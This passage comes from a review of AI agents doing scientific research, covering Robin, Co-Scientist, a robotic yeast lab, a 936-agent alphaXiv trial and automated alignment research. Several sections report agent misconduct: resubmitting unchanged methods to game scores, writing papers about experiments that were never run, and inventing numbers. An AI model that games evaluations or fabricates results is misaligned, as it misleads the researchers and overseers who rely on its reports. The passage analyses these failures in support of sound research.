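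The rates may not apply to newer models, since Ríos-García and colleagues tested none released in 2026. According to Science News, reasoning models have not yet been tried on the study's tasks. GPT-OSS-120B is arguably an exception, because the study's appendix mentions its reasoning tokens, but its formatting errors make it a poor test of reasoning models. Eulig's runs with Opus 4.6 suggest that unsupported explanations were still a problem in early 2026. However, GPT-6 Astra later succeeded with altered physical laws, which it could hardly have done if it had ignored most of its results.

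Applying the same labels to newer models would not give a straightforward comparison. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw reasoning of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. If a model revises its hypotheses in hidden text and shows only the next tool call, a labeller will find few hypotheses and no updates, even if the model used the evidence well.

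## Hypotheses judged by scientists and tested in real laboratories

Nobody knows the result of a real laboratory experiment in advance, so a correct prediction there is more impressive than one in a simulated world, whose designers know its laws. But real experiments are slow and expensive, and people usually choose what to test and do much of the bench work. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, yet Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". How much we can infer about an agent from a confirmed finding depends on which parts of that cycle the agent carried out.

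### From an eye disease to a glaucoma drug

Robin, a system built by the research non-profit FutureHouse, combines three agents. Crow and Falcon search the scientific literature, and Finch analyses data. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, but Robin used older language models, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

In *Put the Lab in the Loop*, researchers had Robin study dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin wrote questions about the disease, answered them from the literature and listed ten mechanisms that might contribute to it. It drafted a laboratory test for each mechanism, and Claude ranked the drafts by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked draft concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the retina that engulf and clear away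 debris. Robin proposed that increasing this process, called phagocytosis, would help patients. It then found 30 existing drugs that might do this and ranked them, also by comparing them in pairs.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that people tested ten of the drugs on cells. Finch analysed the data and found that a research compound called Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. Robin then suggested sequencing the RNA of treated cells to see which genes the compound had affected. It also used the first round of drug results to propose a second list. The best drug on that list was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

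Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 1.89-fold compared with cells that received only DMSO, a solvent for drugs, so the solvent can't explain the difference. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports a 1.75-fold increase when people analysed the same experiment. Both analyses found an effect, but the gap between them shows how much such an estimate depends on the analyst's choices.

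The hypothesis is that the drug increases phagocytosis and that more phagocytosis slows the loss of sight. The experiments tested only the first claim. The second still needs to be tested in animal studies and clinical trials. Robin chose this mechanism over nine others by comparing written proposals.

The RNA sequencing leaves a similar gap. Y-27632 raised the activity of ABCA1 about threefold. This gene makes a pump that moves fats out of cells, and earlier research had linked it to macular degeneration. The compound might increase phagocytosis by raising ABCA1 activity, or it might have the two effects independently, and the sequencing result would be the same either way. Blocking ABCA1 before adding the compound would distinguish these explanations, because the increase in phagocytosis should disappear only if it depends on the gene. Sequencing also measures thousands of genes at once,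 so it will often find one with a plausible connection to the disease.

Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin generated all the hypotheses, choices of experiment, data analyses and main figures, while people carried out the physical experiments. *Put the Lab in the Loop* describes a larger role for people. They reviewed the ranked drugs before testing them, told Robin which type of analysis to run on the results, and decided when a drug was good enough to end the cycle. Robin therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can judge when to stop.

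There is better evidence that Robin used its experimental results, because ripasudil, the best drug on its second list, acts on the same enzyme as the best drug on its first. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a literature search might have led Robin to ripasudil anyway. Researchers could settle the matter by giving Robin altered results from the first round, much as Zhang and Li altered data from individual cells. If the second list stayed the same, the first-round experiment would have contributed nothing to it.

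Scientists also disputed how new the idea was. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that readers of the 2025 preprint pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease, and that its researchers would have struggled to reach the idea without their agents. It agreed that the idea was not a bold leap like AlphaGo's famous move 37.

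The approach had precedents too. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) screened for compounds that increase phagocytosis in human RPE cells. Robin's contribution was probably to combine this strategy with this class of drug and this form of the disease. In a May 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues make a stronger claim to novelty for another of Robin's proposals, to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with the experimental drug KL001.

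The Robin team also estimates that the system cut the thinking work in a discovery cycle from about 900 hours to less than two, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The estimate excludes the time people spent in the laboratory and does not measure whether the hypotheses were better than a specialist's.

### Ranking ideas by tournament

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which *Nature* published on the same day as Robin, describes a group of agents that run on Gemini and work mostly on choosing among hypotheses before anyone tests them. One agent proposes hypotheses, one groups similar ones, one reviews them for errors, and one compares them in simulated debates. Another combines and rewrites the winners, which then compete again.

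The rankings use Elo ratings, which chess players also use. In the standard formula, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another is expected to win about 76 per cent of debates between them. A win raises a hypothesis's rating, and an unexpected win raises it more. The agents check claims against papers and databases, but no new experiment affects the result. A high rating therefore means that a language model usually prefers the hypothesis to its rivals, and this preference may or may not correlate with whether the hypothesis is true.

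Google's researchers and their collaborators tried Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems. The simplest test of its hypotheses was on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, where the question was whether a compound kills cancer cells. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Co-Scientist, without further human input, proposed a compound called KIRA6, which nobody had tried against this cancer. In the most favourable comparison, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells. Co-Scientist also proposed existing drugs for the same disease. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), expert oncologists reviewed these proposals and chose which ones to test.

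The liver study put hypotheses from Co-Scientist and a scientist through the same test. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to liver scarring. Epigenomic changes alter how a cell packages and marks its DNA, which affects which genes are active. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three proteins involved in these changes. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two others after reading the literature.

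The team then used human stem cells to grow small liver-like structures, called organoids, in which the collagen-producing cells glowed. Adding the signalling protein TGFβ caused scarring, which made the organoids glow more. The controls were organoids without TGFβ and organoids with TGFβ but no drug. The researchers counted cells at the same time to check that a drug wasn't reducing the glow by poisoning them.

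| Protein to block | Proposed by | Drugs tested | Reduced scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | vorinostat | yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | three drugs | yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | one drug | no, and it was toxic |
| EZH2 | scientist | one drug | no |
| SMARCA2/4 | scientist | one drug | no |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's did. The design is good, but the scale is very small. If two of the five targets had succeeded at random, both would have been Co-Scientist's 30 per cent of the time. The comparison also involves only one scientist. He tested each of his targets with a single drug, so the failures may be due to the drugs rather than the targets.

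The assay has limits that affect both sides. The researchers added each drug together with TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scarring, but many patients already have scars. The organoids also lack immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases. The idea of using vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, wasn't entirely new. Guan and colleagues say nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier experiments in which it reduced scarring in rodents.

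Co-Scientist also recommended measuring gene activity in single cells and mapping which stretches of DNA were open. TGFβ had altered the DNA's structure near 636 genes. Vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91 per cent and a BRD4 inhibitor by 43 per cent. Three drugs already known to reduce scarring, which act on signalling rather than directly on the packaging of DNA, reduced it by 84 to 100 per cent. Guan and colleagues conclude that epigenomic changes play an important part in the disease.

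These percentages alone don't support that conclusion well, because any drug that stops cells from scarring might also keep their DNA in its normal state. Stronger evidence comes from testing the proposed cause directly: scarring fell when vorinostat and the BRD4 inhibitors acted on proteins that control DNA packaging. But drugs against two other such proteins, DNMT1 and EZH2, had no useful effect, so the results favour a role for particular proteins over one for epigenomic changes in general.

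In this study, Co-Scientist proposed targets and methods. Researchers chose the question, ran the experiments and, together with Google, wrote the published interpretation. They did not return any hypothesis to Co-Scientist for a second round like the one that led Robin to ripasudil.

### An answer that only the researchers knew

The test on antimicrobial resistance used a question whose answer the researchers had found but not published. The question was how cf-PICIs, pieces of bacterial DNA that can make the protein shell of a virus and travel between bacteria inside it, spread among different species. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, report that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched what years of experiments had shown. cf-PICIs take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and the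 tails determine which species the DNA can enter. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the system took days to reach its hypothesis.

In one respect this is the cleanest of Co-Scientist's three tests, because the correct answer was fixed beforehand and ranked first, so nobody could search a long list afterwards for a match. It also shows that a hypothesis can be right without any experiment by the agent, since the researchers had already done the work. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because it was a single question, posed by people who knew it had a definite answer and had worded it around the right puzzle. Some of the facts needed to guess the answer may also have been in print. Gottweis and colleagues assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses and found that some of the others opened new lines of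 research in their laboratories.

The value of the test depends on the researchers having kept their result to themselves. If a laboratory described its unpublished findings to a model while asking for help, the model could later state the correct explanation without having come up with it. To find out whether the idea came from the model or the laboratory, an outsider would need a record of what the laboratory told the model and when the model first stated the idea. An even better test would be to give the model the same question and only the published literature.

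### A yeast laboratory that reuses its failures

In a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, most of the hypotheses came from inductive logic programming rather than a language model. This method finds explicit logical rules consistent with a set of facts. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes the study, which appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. The team assembled about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology and used the method to derive 735 logic programs from them. The researchers combined these programs with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells to get 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

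The researchers then selected hypotheses involving five of the amino acids. A language model designed the experiments, taking into account what the laboratory could do, and translated them into instructions for the equipment. Robots measured out the liquids, grew the cells and took samples. People moved plates between workstations and replenished supplies.

Some of the predictions failed. For instance, arginine didn't rescue yeast from lithium. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, but it didn't accumulate inside the cells as predicted, so the proposed mechanism was probably wrong.

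The most interesting result came from a failed prediction. The system had predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment didn't support the predicted mechanism. The researchers then used the new chemical measurements in a regression model to rank compounds that might better explain resistance. This led them to aminoadipate, which yeast produces when it makes lysine. In a new experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7 per cent for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre.

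This is a complete example of revising a hypothesis. The system abandoned one explanation, derived another from the data, and tested it on fresh cells, so it was confirmed with different data from those that suggested it. However, the regression model found the new candidate. The study is therefore good evidence that an automated laboratory can complete this cycle, but much weaker evidence that a language model can.

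The system also kept failed results available for later use. When it proposed that proline would protect against formic acid, its database already held relevant measurements, because an earlier experiment had used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave it a lower priority without running another experiment. The agents in CausaLab often did not check their hypotheses against earlier data in this way.

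The table sets out who did what in the best-documented cases.

| | Robin | Co-Scientist, liver | Co-Scientist, resistance | Yeast system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | people | people | people | people |
| Proposed the hypothesis | Robin | Co-Scientist, and one scientist for comparison | Co-Scientist | logic programming, then people selected |
| Designed the experiment | Robin | people, with methods suggested by Co-Scientist | people, beforehand | language model |
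| Ran the experiment | people | people | people, beforehand | robots, with people's help |
| Revised the hypothesis | Robin | no second round | no second round | regression model and logic system |

People chose the question in every case. Where an experiment came after the proposal, they also kept at least some control over what to test, except perhaps when they followed Robin's rankings.

### What scientists think of the models' ideas

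These laboratory studies cover a few questions each. A much larger study asked working scientists to judge ideas without testing them. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Language models generated hypotheses about the puzzle in each paper, and the paper's authors rated these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The 6,749 scientists who took part gave 25,139 sets of ratings.

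Authors asked about their own papers know the puzzle better than anyone, but they also know which answer they settled on, and may find a hypothesis more probable because it resembles theirs. This could explain why the survey found that scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, though ordinary caution could explain it too. Only one person participated for every 18 preprints, and those who accepted the invitation may have had unusual views about AI.

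The models' most consistent shortcoming was that they all proposed null hypotheses far less often than people did. A null hypothesis is that something has no effect, for example that a drug leaves phagocytosis unchanged when everyone expects it to help.

Leaving out the null hypothesis matters less when an experiment has a control group. Comparing ripasudil with DMSO tests whether the drug has no effect, even if Robin never wrote that possibility down. The omission matters more when the field believes in an effect that doesn't exist, because the discovery would be that there is no effect. Like the experimenter who left the fifth rule off the list for the blicket machine, an agent that never considers the null hypothesis may see no value in the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

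Bao and colleagues also found a related change across 39 million papers published from 2010 to 2025. The share without null statements rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing suggests that language models may have contributed, but many other things changed in those years, and a trend across all of science can't show that language models caused the rise.

Models without extended reasoning tended to give similar hypotheses to one another, while reasoning models produced a range as diverse as the human authors' own. This is encouraging for a system like Co-Scientist, which needs different ideas to compare. But a diverse list can still omit the right answer, and reasoning models, like the others, proposed too few null hypotheses.

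Language models did poorly as judges. Their scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and they strongly favoured hypotheses written by language models when rating novelty. That preference would not distort a tournament in which every entry is machine-written, but an inability to tell good ideas from mediocre ones would still skew the results and affect which ideas reach the people who decide what to test.

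The researchers improved on this by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. It outperformed leading models by up to 27 per cent and agreed with the experts more closely than reviewers agreed with one another. But it also learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas. The survey did not include experiments to test the hypotheses, so a highly rated hypothesis may be one that scientists would fund but that is false.

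### Many proposals and a few confirmations

A confirmed hypothesis is hard to interpret when it was selected from many candidates, because a laboratory that tests enough ideas will confirm some by chance. Robin started with ten mechanisms and 30 drugs, and people tested ten of the drugs in the first round. The yeast system had 1,933 candidates, and people chose which amino acids to study.

If none of ten drugs works but each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work by luck, the chance that at least one appears to work is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. If the laboratory counts only drugs that succeed in two independent tests, the chance of any false success drops to about 2.5 per cent. The laboratory also needs to repeat the experiment to estimate the size of the effect, because the drug with the highest reading in a group has usually benefited from some luck.

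Luck can't easily account for results as large as Robin's if they recur in fresh cells. A harder problem is deciding who deserves the credit for a success. Let $p$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, $s$ the chance that a true one passes the experiment, and $\alpha$ the chance that a false one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a hypothesis is true once it has passed is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

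Suppose one in ten of a system's hypotheses is true, and each experiment has $s = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. If the laboratory tests hypotheses at random, about an eighth will pass, and 64 per cent of those will be true. If experts first discard enough bad hypotheses that half of the remaining ones are true, about 43 per cent will pass, and 94 per cent of those will be true.

A confirmed hypothesis is more trustworthy when experts chose it for testing. But its confirmation is weaker evidence about the system that proposed it, because a system whose proposals were true half the time would produce the same results without expert help. When oncologists choose among Co-Scientist's proposals and the chosen drugs kill leukaemia cells, both the system and the oncologists deserve credit for the result.

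Researchers could separate the two by testing a random sample of the proposals that the experts rejected. If these passed nearly as often as the selected ones, the experts were adding little. To compare the system with the scientists it is meant to help, researchers could mix in proposals from human specialists and hide who wrote each one from the people who select and test them. Guan and colleagues did part of this by including two human choices. Researchers could also commit beforehand to testing whatever the system ranks first, which is close to how the resistance test worked.

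All of these designs cost money, because they require a laboratory to test ideas it expects to fail. Zitnik contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing and a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biology each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so laboratories have good reason to let experts choose what to test. But each choice the experts make makes it a little harder to tell what the agent could have done alone.

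## Agents that carry out whole computational studies

When an experiment is a program, an agent can run it without anyone at a laboratory bench. The agent can propose a hypothesis, write the code, read the output and try again within the hour, and no one has to choose which of its ideas to test. Computational research is therefore the best place to see what an agent does when it controls most of the research cycle.

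### A society of 936 agents

Between August and November 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks on a platform set up by alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss papers before peer review. The organisers' report, *A Society of AI Scientists*, has 43 authors and came out on 19 November (Torres 2026, newsletter *No. 036*).

The trial grew from one laboratory to five and then 35, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. Within a topic, each agent typically chose its own hypothesis, design and analysis and took a single study from literature review to publication, Times Higher Education reports. Most of the experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion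 parameters. It is uncertain how closely people kept to their limited role because the laboratories reported their own interventions, as the Vietnamese news article *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (Soha) points out.

The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages, some of which show them changing their minds. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of posting the claim. One message began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Maier says that nobody imposed this habit. It is a more promising sign of belief revision than the labelled chemistry traces, in which agents often ignored a result. But the number of corrections doesn't show how many wrong claims went uncorrected, and an agent that corrects a headline within hours probably posted it too soon.

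### Papers that read well

To compare the agents' studies with human research, the organisers used two AI judges, which scored 202 agent papers and similar human preprints out of 10 without being told who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a Russian news article, gives the average scores:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
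| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' two-point lead on rigour is the less trustworthy half of this result. Times Higher Education says the novelty and significance ratings were based on text, and the rigour scores presumably were too. The same trial found that agents who reviewed papers from the text alone overlooked errors in the code. A reviewer who reads only the text can tell whether a paper describes careful work, but not whether the code did what the paper says. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of them.

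The agents' papers had one real safeguard, a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source output files. Invented numbers had been a serious problem in earlier systems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that in an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or made-up numbers. A ledger prevents this, but a number can match its output file even when the program ran the wrong experiment.

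The lower score for novelty is easier to believe. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, language models favoured machine-written hypotheses when rating novelty, and a similar bias here would have made the gap look smaller. A cruder count also shows a much larger gap, with 89 per cent of the human papers introducing a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers.

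Still, the comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because people usually abandon some projects and post only the ones they think worth reading, whereas nearly every agent in the trial published the one study it ran. A fairer comparison would include the projects that the human authors dropped. The budgets may also have pushed agents towards small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, which they tended to choose when people gave them no direction.

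Soha reports that in 156 cases someone checked important review criticisms by rerunning the code and comparing the data, and that the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of them. This figure is widely repeated, but the article doesn't make clear whether the conclusion was the paper's or the reviewer's. If it was the paper's, and each case was a different paper, at least 8 per cent of the 936 studies had reached a wrong main conclusion. If it was the reviewer's, reviewers were wrong in about half of the cases checked. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that half of all the agents' studies were wrong, because the 156 cases had already attracted serious criticism.

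In the last week of the trial, one laboratory founded a journal whose agent reviewers examined and ran the submitted code, and they found flaws that text-only reviews had missed. Running the code changed the verdict about as often as it confirmed it, which is a strong argument for including this step in reviews.

### Two questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

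The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far they can be controlled. The other was about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, and included a request for a detector to warn when new data had drifted from the old.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 to spend on the language model and separate credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

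The agents went wrong when they tested their hypotheses. The agent working on the detector rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, after small experiments, mostly on data it had shifted artificially. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach. Instead, it argued that no detector of this kind could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

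By Bayes' rule, a null result from a small experiment is only weak evidence against an approach. Suppose an approach has a 50 per cent chance of working, and an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making a useless approach look successful. If a large experiment would detect a working approach nine times in ten, a null result lowers the probability that the approach works to about 10 per cent. A null result from a small experiment that would detect it only three times in ten lowers the probability to 42 per cent, which gives the agent hardly any reason to give up. Even if all six approaches had failed, a seventh might have worked.

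The personas agent stopped exploring too soon for a different reason. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it dropped two of the methods after five hours because the first had given some basic positive results. It later ran a good test that gave a rival method the same training budget. The result overturned the main claim of its paper, and the agent accepted this. By then, though, it had settled on a narrower question than the one it started with.

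Both agents could request reviews from another agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance. In the detector project, it identified the main flaw, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing could work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. But an agent can make any paper honest by narrowing its claims to match weak evidence, and this leaves the original question unanswered.

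The two rejected papers are limited evidence of how well agents can do research. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing could not report that the question remained open. No person tried the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken much longer. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not that they did worse than a researcher would in a week.

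Another possible explanation was a software fault in the scaffold, which had forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex. This agent did better by working with real shifted data, but it spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly. The money ran out in just over two days, and this run also ended with a weak negative result. The scaffold was therefore probably not the main problem, though two models and two questions provide limited evidence about research in general.

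### A score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on another research task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

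Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the results so far, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

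$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on three benchmarks has an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method has to improve on every benchmark to score above 0. The program also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

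The scores rose for all ten failures, and the improvements extended beyond the tests the agents were optimising for. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to larger models. In almost every case, the models also behaved better in multi-turn conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

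For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This does not show that the agents had better ideas, because the researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If each attempt by an agent had only a 3 per cent chance of beating the best human idea, the chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts would beat it is $1 - 0.97^{150}$, or about 99 per cent. The best of many noisy scores is also partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, a problem that a researcher might have fixed after one round of feedback. Chen and colleagues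 do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

They also ran 30 searches that started from the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. They take this to suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is plausible for problems like these, where an agent can soon tell from the score whether a starting idea was any good. But people had already provided the most important guidance by choosing the failures, selecting and validating the benchmarks, and deciding which shortcuts to forbid.

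### Why a question is harder than a score

These two studies differ mostly in the consequences of a failed attempt. An agent with a score can try a bad method, see a low number half an hour later and go back to the best method so far, so the failure does no lasting harm. An agent with an open question has to decide for itself what a disappointing result means. If it misreads a weak experiment as a refutation, it rejects a good hypothesis, and nothing in its environment will correct the mistake. More attempts then don't help the way they do in a search for the highest score, because fifty weak experiments on fifty hypotheses can produce fifty unjustified rejections.

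An agent can also score well without understanding why its method works. The evaluation program in the alignment study tested the trained model, not the agent's explanation. This may not matter to someone who wants a less sycophantic model, but someone studying why models become sycophantic needs a correct explanation, and a high score doesn't provide one. In a smaller example from CausaLab, GPT-5.2-high correctly predicted a crystal's frequency from an incomplete causal graph.

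The two aims can even call for opposite behaviour. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Scientists also repeat experiments, but they use all the results to get a better estimate, while these agents aimed to keep only the highest score. Doing so can raise an agent's place on a leaderboard but doesn't help it learn whether the method works.

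Someone must also check that the score measures the right thing. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the researchers used several. Much research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in work that is hard to supervise, agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The claim that no detector could exist was a similar error, although a reader who knew the subject well spotted it.

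### Which errors better models remove

The organisers of the alphaXiv trial expect stronger models to make fewer coding and execution errors, but say that original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on people. There is good evidence for the prediction about errors. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report four attempts to have a team of six agents, using models from 2025, write a machine-learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. When one project's training runs timed out, the system gradually replaced the planned method with a much simpler one, so it was no longer testing its hypothesis. Only months later, the agents in the NeurIPS projects needed no engineering help except with one fault in the scaffold.

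The agents in those attempts also made errors of interpretation, which can look like errors of execution. They described an error of exactly zero as a successful test of the hypothesis, although such a result almost always means that something has broken. They drew conclusions from experiments run only once, with a single random seed. In one project, they kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline, the standard method they wanted to improve on, performed 95 per cent below its published level.

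A broken baseline makes the comparison meaningless even if every later step is correct. Suppose the published method scores 100 and the agent's version scores 5. A modified version that scores 8 is 60 per cent better than the baseline, but this doesn't show whether the modification would help a working version. Better coding makes a broken baseline less likely, but an agent still has to notice when one appears, and that requires knowing the field well enough to expect a score near 100.

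The one attempt that succeeded handled a failed hypothesis well. The system tried to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt were inconsistent. When this didn't work, the system investigated why. It found that well-trained models refuse such prompts in nearly identical words, so their answers look consistent and the detector classifies the prompts as safe. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper. Unlike the argument that no detector could exist, this negative result came with an explanation that others could test. The agents don't deserve all the credit, because people selected the idea and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft.

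There is less evidence about how agents choose questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent find its own question within a broad area. All five final runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers who read only the papers rated them at or near conference workshop level. During the 13 development runs, however, changes to the one or two sentences that set the area coincided with large changes in the questions the agent considered and chose. Some dependence on instructions is expected, but it means that whoever writes those sentences partly chooses the question.

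In *IdeaTaste* (2026), human evaluators rated agents' research proposals below human papers from the same year on soundness, contribution and feasibility. Four of the six models tested were from 2026, so the gap can't be due entirely to older models. However, the evaluators judged the agents' proposals to be machine-written far more often than the human papers, which may have lowered the proposals' ratings.

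Stronger models may still learn to choose and interpret better than these results show. Opus 4.8 produced better papers with extended reasoning than without it, and Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5. Some of the failures they describe have little to do with originality. An agent that understood how little a small experiment can rule out would have kept more of its hypotheses, and a developer could train that skill on problems with known answers, as Igoe and colleagues did for belief revision.

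Training an agent to recognise a question worth asking is harder, because there is no obvious score to reward. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide one, since those in their study found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one. If the reviewers judge only the text, an agent trained on their scores could learn to write more convincing papers without doing better research.

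## Adding explicit inference, record-keeping and experiment selection

Several of the failures so far seem to come from a missing step. Agents in the gene networks had trouble working out what each fault predicted, and agents in the number game kept choosing tests that could not refute their guesses. Researchers can check this by having ordinary software do the suspect step and leaving the rest to the language model. If performance recovers, that step was probably the weak one. This inference is safest when only one part of the system changes, because a new scaffold often also adds computing, instructions or knowledge of the task.

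### A model that proposes rules and a program that weighs them

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* changes one part of its system at a time. The system plays a version of Zendo, a board game about hidden rules. The player sees one scene of coloured blocks that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each follows it. Finally, the player judges eight test scenes, half of which follow the rule, so guessing would get four right on average.

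The system keeps a small pool of rules written in English. After each result it does the following:

1. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit the results worst and leaves the best ones alone.
2. GPT-3.5 turns each rule into code, which computes what the rule predicts for any scene.
3. The software gives each rule a weight, based on how simple it is and how well it fits the results.
4. The software draws a new pool at random in proportion to the weights, which copies strong rules and drops weak ones.
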